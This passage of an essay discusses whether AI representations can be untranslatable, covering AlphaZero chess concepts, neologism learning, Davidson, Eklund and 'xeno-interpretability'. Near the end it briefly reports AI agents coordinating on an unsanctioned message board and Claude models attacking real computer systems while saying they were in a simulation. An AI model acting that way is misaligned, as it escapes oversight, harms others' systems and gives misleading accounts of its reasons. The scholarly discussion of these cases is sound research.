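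The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakens the squares around Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained its purpose in ordinary chess terms. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

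Another concept was harder to learn. It involved giving up material for space and active pieces, sometimes at the expense of the king's safety. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. In other puzzles, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more conventional one.

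Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies chess ideas and how it weighs them. People learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and these rules limit which plans they consider. If that is right, much of what the grandmasters learned was new combinations of things they already understood, such as the bishop manoeuvre, which has no name but is made of parts that do.

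The filters also limit what the result shows about alien content. Concepts that only AlphaZero could use would probably have failed the teaching test, along with those that applied to a single position. The study shows that people can probably learn some concepts from a superhuman system trained without human data, but not what share of the system's concepts they could learn, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidates before any grandmaster saw a puzzle.

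### New words for a model's concepts

Puzzles suit chess, where an expert can work out the idea from a few good examples. In other areas, a word for the concept would help. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, proposed creating new words for people and language models to share. Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed the method further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

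The researchers add an embedding for a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that embedding, using examples of text that show the concept. Because the rest of the model stays the same, the word can bring out only behaviour that the model was already capable of. For example, if the training examples are all very short answers and the new word is "flurb", a request for a flurb answer should then produce a short one. The method worked for text length, flattery and deliberately incorrect answers, and for more complex concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models. It also works for learning several new words together.

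The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. It defined the word that produced incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such definitions, they replaced the new word in the prompt with its definition and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This "plug-in evaluation" is a useful safeguard because a model can easily produce a plausible definition that has nothing to do with how it uses the word.

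But some of the definitions contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept for a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model. A definition can therefore pass the plug-in evaluation, which tests whether the words work on the model, and still mislead people. A test of human understanding would have to check whether someone who has read the definition can recognise new examples, as the grandmasters had to do with new positions.

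Flattery and text length are also concepts people had before training began. The method does not require this, since the examples could come from a direction in activation space that nobody has managed to label. The model could then learn a word for that direction straight away, but people would know how to use the word only if they could see what the examples had in common.

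## Whether any representation is untranslatable

People might never see what the examples of some AI concepts have in common. Cappelen and Dever's map-making AI raises the further possibility that people are unable to see it, because the AI's representations have no human translation.

### From strange maps to untranslatable ones

Cappelen and Dever tell the map story in one paragraph and don't number its premises, but the reasoning seems to be this:

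1. An AI that is free to redesign its maps may abandon human conventions.
2. Each convention it abandons takes away something people use to interpret maps, such as a familiar projection or a legend.
3. If it abandons enough of them, people have nothing left to use.
4. Its maps are then untranslatable.

Some evidence supports step 1. Pierucci and colleagues review experiments in which AI agents learned to cooperate and developed their own ways to communicate. Kottur and colleagues found that such agents could do their task almost perfectly with signals that people struggled to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. But Kottur's agents were exchanging facts about the colour, shape and style of simple objects, so the content of their signals was ordinary.

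Step 2 is true for someone who has only the maps, though some conventions matter less than others. Anyone with the formula can undo an odd projection, and Poincaré's dictionary similarly translates hyperbolic geometry into Euclidean terms. Step 3 is weaker, because it assumes that people can interpret a map only through its conventions. Even without a legend, someone with access to the AI could change the landscape and see how the map changes, or change the map and see where the AI goes.

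Step 4 assumes that a text nobody can read has no translation. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but texts written in it presumably record things that we could write in English.

Cappelen and Dever also have a more general argument that avoids this gap. Translation pairs expressions that have the same content, so if an AI has contents that people lack, no human expression can be paired with them. The argument is valid, but the hard part is showing that an AI has such contents. The oddity of the maps doesn't help to show this, since Cappelen and Dever themselves hold that alien content is independent of the structure of the representation that carries it.

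### Four ways for translation to fail

People might call a representation untranslatable only because they have no word for what it represents. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a disease that nobody has detected. Goodfire's scale of words that nearly rhyme with "-ore" is a real example, and it takes one sentence to explain.

In other cases a description exists but is too long for anyone to take in. Suppose an AI classifies patients by 40 yes-or-no symptoms, and its verdicts follow no pattern. The only way to describe its category is to list the verdict for each of the $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion entries. Reading the list at one entry a second would take about 35,000 years. Every entry is in plain English, so the category is translatable, but nobody could grasp the translation. Similarly, in Cappelen and Dever's mortgage story, the bank finally tells Lucie that the chain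 of calculations behind her score is too long for a person to understand.

More radically, a representation might belong to no logical category that people use. English sentences typically name things and describe them, with help from words such as "and" and "every". An AI's representations might neither name nor describe anything. Examples are hard to give, because putting the content into English tends to turn it into names and descriptions.

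Or the pattern might represent nothing, in which case there is nothing to translate. Llama's apparent "carry the one" signal, for example, passed a standard test even though the network seems not to use it.

A researcher could see the same unlabelled pattern in all four cases, but they call for different responses. We can coin a missing word, and a computer can store a description that no person could read. Only a missing logical category, or a property that people were incapable of learning, would rule out translation in principle.

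### Quine's linguist and Davidson's objection

In 1960 the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who meets a community with an unknown language and no interpreter. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist says "gavagai" in other situations and notes when people agree. Quine called this "radical translation", and argued that the evidence would always fit more than one translation. For example, people would agree in exactly the same situations if "gavagai" meant "undetached part of a rabbit". His argument gives no reason to think that a language could have no translation at all.

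Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of truth relative to a conceptual scheme makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a way of organising experience. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson associated schemes with sets of languages that translate into each other, so a different scheme would have to involve a language that doesn't translate into ours.

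If someone says that a completely untranslatable language expresses a conceptual scheme, they presumably mean that its sentences are largely true. Davidson thought that without a translation we can't understand what it would mean for those sentences to be true. He took his account of truth from the logician Alfred Tarski, and that account relies on translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

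Davidson also considered the case where only part of a language fails to translate. An interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time, and can do this only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. When a speaker then says something odd, the interpreter can attribute it either to a strange concept or to a mistaken belief involving an ordinary concept. Davidson held that the evidence does not force the interpreter to conclude that the concept is strange.

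A common objection to Davidson's principle is that it confuses the limits of an interpreter with the limits of what there is to interpret. Thomas Nagel imagined people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They could never translate a physicist's account of general relativity, but the account would still be about something. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández Iglesias raises a different objection, that the principle is incompatible with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. A toddler's vocabulary has no translation for "mortgage", for example, but the toddler can later learn the word. Hernández Iglesias argues that the principle conflicts with the rest of Davidson's programme, without defending conceptual relativism.

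One of Cappelen and Dever's own two replies is that an interpreter may do everything right and still get no translation. We could recognise that aliens are intelligently sorting objects into groups and find that none of our categories matches their groups. This seems possible, but someone who has got that far knows that the aliens are classifying things and can see which things go together, which is usually enough to start learning the category.

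Their other reply, which they consider more important, is that an AI may have none of the things radical translation requires. Depending on the version, these are beliefs and desires, rational action, or knowledge. This reply is weaker for current systems than for the image classifiers and GPT-3 they had in mind. Pierucci and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents used an unsanctioned message board, divided up work and shared discoveries. Whether or not such agents have desires, an interpreter has plenty of purposeful behaviour to study. An awkward consequence of the reply is that the fewer belief-like and goal-like states a system has, the less reason there is to think its outputs mean anything.

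### What would make it content

Cappelen and Dever take this problem seriously. They imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no intentions and doesn't take part in any conventions. Alex replies that these are human ways of meaning things, and that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places.

To explain what is wrong with Alex's answer, Cappelen and Dever compare meaning with recessions. A recession is a kind of slowdown in economic growth, so a society without banks or money could still have one if its bartering slowed down, but not merely because everybody needed a haircut. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives a system its content must explain why its signals are true in some situations and false in others, and the position of some quartz can't explain that.

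When content is so alien that we may not know what sort of thing needs explaining, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what content is for. In their example, the outputs of an AI that guides the world economy might represent probability distributions over strategies in certain games. We would have reason to accept this interpretation if it best explained how well the AI guides the economy and how well it organises itself to do so. If even the purpose of content were different for the AI, they would look for common ground at a more abstract level, and they see no limit to how often this might be needed.

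Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that there is an endless series of such levels, each determining the one below. He thinks it more likely that one general account explains what gives any expression its meaning, and that accounts for particular languages are special cases of it. He also notes that people may talk as if AI systems have contents only because doing so is convenient.

Cappelen and Dever are less pessimistic about actual AI systems, which they call "fundamentally different, but not alien", than about their imaginary map-maker. People build these systems for tasks such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, so the systems share some of our ways of classifying things.

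### Eklund's three kinds of alien language

Eklund criticises Cappelen and Dever for not asking whether the alien languages they mention are possible. He finds three kinds of alien language in their discussion.

The mildest candidate for an alien language is one with strange predicates, like Nelson Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed by then. Eklund thinks languages with such predicates are obviously possible, and some human languages may well contain words that would seem this strange to outsiders. He doesn't count these languages as alien, because their strange words are still predicates.

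In another kind, sentences have truth conditions, but their parts belong to unfamiliar logical categories. Eklund discusses a language devised by Agustín Rayo in which all the symbols belong to one category and strings of them correspond to sets of possible worlds. The symbols work more like coordinates than like names or descriptions.

A toy example shows how much of such a language we could translate. Suppose there are two towns, each either wet or dry, which gives four possible situations. A sentence in this language is a string of symbols that is true in some of the four and false in the others. For example, "Kel mo" is true when both towns are wet and when both are dry, so we can translate it as "The towns have the same weather". There are only 16 sets of situations, and English can describe any of them, if necessary by listing the situations with "or" between them. We could therefore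 give the exact truth conditions of every sentence without deciding what "kel" contributes. The example shows that an alien structure need not prevent us from knowing when a sentence is true, although English might not be able to describe every set if there were unlimited situations.

A related worry, which Eklund calls the "disguise objection", is that a seemingly alien language may only be a familiar one that looks different. Peter Sullivan suggests that if a language built its sentences entirely from expressions of one type, that type would have to be very different from names or predicates, and the thought behind it would be alien to us. On this view, names wouldn't work because "Socrates Plato" expresses nothing. Eklund replies that a community could easily adopt the convention that putting two names side by side means their bearers are identical. The language would then look alien but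 express something familiar. So someone who presents an alien language has to show both that it represents anything and that it isn't a familiar language in disguise.

The most extreme kind has no sentences with truth conditions. Some philosophers already think that parts of human language are like this. According to expressivists, "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and doesn't describe a fact. Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that GPT-3 might express constraints on probability functions need not be very foreign either. The constraint

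$$P(\text{rain})\ge 2P(\text{snow})$$

is not itself true or false of the weather, but we can express it by calling rain at least twice as likely as snow. Eklund would find it more alien if a language described the world, much as ordinary statements do, but aimed at something other than truth. One model is the old proposal to explain meaning by what would prove a sentence rather than by what would make it true.

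Eklund believes that languages of both these more radical kinds are possible. He has found no good argument against them, and he thinks it would be surprising if human languages happened to include every possible kind. He doesn't rely on examples, because he accepts that each one may be disputed. His argument shifts the burden of proof to those who deny that such languages are possible, more than it proves that they are. It also concerns only possible languages, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a trained network is to have one.

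An alien language can still be learnable. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), Eklund defines one language as alien relative to another if it has extra kinds of expression or extra ways of combining them. By this definition, predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic, yet students routinely learn it. Propositional logic can only treat "everyone is wise" and "Socrates is wise" as two unanalysed letters, so it can't show why one follows from the other. Eklund calls a language "thoroughly alien" if it builds its sentences from unfamiliar parts instead of adding such parts to familiar ones.

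Eklund gives maps less importance in *Alien Structure* than Cappelen and Dever do. In a review of the book, Mahant (2025) explains that, for Eklund, maps and sentences differ in their vehicles, so maps may express the same kind of propositions as English. Mahant sees a difficulty in this. If very different vehicles can carry the same content, then presumably the same vehicle can carry different contents, and some speakers of what sounds like English might be expressing alien contents. To find out, we would need to know how content depends on speakers' conventions and mental abilities.

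Eklund considers whether an AI's sentences could look like ours but have a different underlying structure. This might happen if people rely on innate mechanisms specific to language, as linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky believe, because deep learning systems acquire language through general-purpose learning. Eklund regards this possibility as speculative and thinks a model may have learned English as it is. He finds less reason to expect human structure in a language that an AI developed for itself.

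### Talking about what angels say

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, denies that there are alien languages in Eklund's sense. If we overheard angels use the word "flurg", we could introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Richardson calls this strategy "piggybacking".

Eklund answers that F might refer to the right thing without representing it in the same way as "flurg" does. He distinguishes describing an alien structure from presenting it. "Socrates is wise" shows that a thing has a property, whereas a single letter "A" with the same meaning doesn't. Richardson replies that this depends on how we read the letter. We could let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest for being wise. Similarly, we could stipulate that F has whatever logical form "flurg" has, or at least the parts of it that matter. Richardson admits that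 this may be impossible in practice but sees no reason why it would be impossible in principle.

The stipulation is easy to make, but making it teaches us nothing about angels. Richardson accepts this and draws a different boundary. We understand a sentence indirectly if we know that it means such-and-such, and directly if we think the thought itself when we hear it. On this account, a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that we don't use for human languages.

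A researcher might know which inputs a direction inside a neural network responds to and how it affects the output, and might even name it, but still be unable to tell by looking whether a new input will activate it. Whether people can acquire that ability depends on human psychology as well as on the network.

### Bridges and borrowed words

Even if an exact translation is impossible, Cappelen and Dever think we could still communicate with an AI, or do something close enough to communicating. One method, which they call bridging, is to find a content of our own that corresponds to the AI's.

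The simplest way to translate a representation is to find a similar one. Two people may associate slightly different things with the name "Aristotle" and still understand each other. Translation can also rely on overlap, as when a verbal description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows. Harder cases need a new rule for mapping one representation to another. Suppose a community uses "ouch" to express pain but has no way of reporting it. We can map each "ouch" to "I am in pain". The two differ in content, because only the report can be true or false, but the mapping still captures a good deal. To find a rule like this for an AI, we would look for something that plays the same role for us as the representation plays for the AI.

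The other method, integration, is to acquire the AI's content ourselves. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI whose red light flashes when it detects some feature that we can't identify. We might introduce the word "gloobish" and defer to the AI about its meaning, which we could do in two ways:

- With semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes".
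- With metasemantic deference, the AI only fixes which property the word stands for. If the AI is detecting property P, "gloobish" means P, and the light is no part of its meaning.

If engineers had wired the light to a duck detector, ducks would have been gloobish under semantic deference, whereas under metasemantic deference the gloobish things would still have been whatever has P.

Semantic deference is easy but gives us little understanding. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could define "iliadic" as whatever a certain Greek phrase from Homer means, and use the word without knowing any Greek. Researchers can similarly refer to an SAE entry by its number without knowing what it represents. Metasemantic deference would make the content our own, but it's unclear whether we can achieve it. Deferring may involve respecting someone as an authority, which may not make sense with an AI. The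 customs by which people pick up words from each other may also not work between people and AIs. Interacting with an AI for long enough might let people acquire its meanings if those come from causal connections, but people might be unable to acquire them if they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust.

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles were attempting something closer to full integration, since they tried to use its concepts in their own play.

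For practical purposes, it may be enough to link an AI's concepts to similar human ones. Cappelen and Dever consider Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. If an AI has no concept of injury, nobody can simply tell it the rule. But people could look for its nearest equivalent by checking whether one of its concepts depends on facts about human flourishing or plays the same role that the idea of harm plays for us.

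### Designation without interpretation

Pierucci and colleagues turn these questions into a research programme. They call the distinctions that a model represents and uses $M$, and the ones that people can adequately relate to their own concepts $H$. The rest are "xeno-representations":

$$X=M\setminus H.$$

"Xeno-interpretability" is the study of $X$. It relies on researchers being able to designate a representation without interpreting it. Designating a representation means picking it out reliably, for example by its coordinates or by a procedure that finds it, while interpreting it means stating in human terms what it represents. Biologists already do something similar with animal sounds. A neural network called TweetyBERT learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings without human labels, and researchers have described the rhythm and ornamentation of sperm whale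 calls in detail, though most of what the calls communicate is still unknown.

The definition depends heavily on the word "adequately". Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. We might call this "a revised expectation", though they suggest that the model's distinction could be more precise. But most feature labels are approximate, and an approximate label often improves with work. Another of their imaginary cases, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. It is a good example of a regularity without a name, but they allow that people could describe it completely, so by their own definition it shouldn't count as a xeno-representation.

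They also suggest that a model could have meaningful states between ideas that people never compare, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A point halfway between the two activations certainly exists, but they accept that it is interesting only if the model uses it systematically. The evidence so far is discouraging. The midpoint between the activations for Monday and Tuesday did not represent midnight, and straight lines between activations often passed through regions where models produced garbled output.

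### What the counting argument counts

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people can describe. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of all possible activations at some layer. Any property of activations corresponds to the subset of $\mathcal Z$ that has it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions can go in one numbered list. If activations can take continuous values, $\mathcal Z$ is infinite, and the list must miss some subsets.

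Georg Cantor proved that any such list of descriptions misses some set of activations. Given an endless sequence of different activations $z_1, z_2, z_3,\dots$, we can build a set that contains each $z_n$ exactly when the $n$th description on the list leaves it out. This set differs from the $n$th described set over $z_n$, so no description on the list fits it.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about alien content, because most subsets are arbitrary collections of activations that the network never treats alike. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave the question of whether trained models have any xeno-representations to experiment.

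Pierucci and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks have finitely many states. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation. If each takes 16 bits, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible activations, and any set of them has a finite description, if only a list of its members. They reply that most of these lists would be impossibly long. Specifying an arbitrary set takes one bit per possible activation, or $2^{65{,}536}$ bits. The model's 8 billion weights, however, take up about 128 billion bits, or roughly $2^{37}$, and those weights and a short program specify every distinction that the model computes. The model therefore cannot compute the vast majority of the distinctions that are too long for us to describe.

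The same counting argument applies to anything with continuous states. The liquid in a thermometer can stand at any height within a range, so there are more sets of heights than descriptions, but this doesn't show that thermometers have thoughts we can't express. The argument also applies to human brains, under the same idealisation.

Even without these problems, the argument would be about the wrong distinctions. Cantor's proof guarantees sets that have no finite description, so nobody could designate them. The programme depends on representations that people can designate but not interpret. Once researchers have located a xeno-representation, its coordinates or the procedure for finding it give it a finite description, but having such a description is very different from being understandable.

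### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues argue more convincingly that interpretability studies keep finding concepts people already had, such as refusal, sentiment and location, because researchers mostly look for human concepts. A probe needs labels, and steering usually starts from a contrast that somebody chose. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge its results by whether people can name them. Pierucci and colleagues compare the apparent absence of alien representations to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no extraterrestrials when there is so much room for them.

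A method that is better at finding features people can name could make other features seem rarer than they are. Suppose a network has 200 features that people could name and 100 that they couldn't, and a method finds half of the first group and 1% of the second. It would find 100 nameable features and one unnameable one. A method that found half of each group would give the same result in a network with 200 nameable features and only two unnameable ones, so the results alone aren't enough to tell the two networks apart.

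This is a good reason not to assume that the familiar findings are complete, but it isn't evidence that the unfamiliar features exist. There is also reason to expect a large overlap between human and model concepts, which Pierucci and colleagues accept. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences.

The puzzle is also smaller than the comparison with Fermi suggests, because SAEs already return many entries that nobody can name, and researchers have less to say about those. Some searches that didn't start from a chosen concept have found unexpected things, including the near-rhymes and a measure of imprecision in scientific writing. Both were easy to explain. That is mildly encouraging, though a discovery that nobody could explain would have been less likely to be published.

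### Recognising a real case

Pierucci and colleagues propose three requirements for a candidate untranslatable representation. Researchers must be able to find the structure reliably in different contexts, changing it must affect what the model does, and attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable answers while the structure stays the same. They recommend comparing its effects with those of random directions of the same size and testing them on fresh data, since a search through thousands of structures will produce a few striking results by chance.

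These requirements would rule out noise and unused signals, but not an ordinary concept that nobody has yet recognised. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count might have met all three before researchers worked out what it was. A candidate could also be a blend of several familiar features, or a small piece of a curve that can be interpreted only as a whole.

A stronger test would be whether people can learn the concept. Participants could study examples that activate the structure strongly and weakly, then predict how strongly new ones would activate it. If they succeeded but could not define the concept, they would have learned a concept that has no word. If they failed while a small computer program succeeded, that would suggest the structure follows a rule that people find hard to learn. Failure would show only that those participants could not learn the concept with that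 training and those examples.

No experiment of this kind could show that a representation is untranslatable in principle. Even the weaker claim that its shortest description is too long to grasp is hard to prove. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any consistent formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string lacks a shorter description. Researchers who have found no short description therefore have no general way to prove that none exists.

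Davidson's argument also raises a practical difficulty for those who reject his conclusion. Evidence that a structure has content must include some evidence of what it tracks and how the model uses it, and the more of this evidence researchers gather, the more they have to base a translation on. A researcher who could say exactly when a structure is active and what follows from it would have an account of its role, and might reasonably wonder what else a translation should provide.

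All the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues name are hypothetical. They discuss Claude models that attacked real computer systems in 2026 while at least one of them repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but they warn that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. It shows only that a model's stated reasons may be a poor guide to what is happening inside it.

The closest things to candidates come from other studies, such as the unlabelled SAE entries, the groups of GPT-2 entries that did not split into simpler features, and the Jacobian lens word lists that made no sense to the researchers. Those studies did not establish that these candidates are stable, that the models use them and that people can't learn them.
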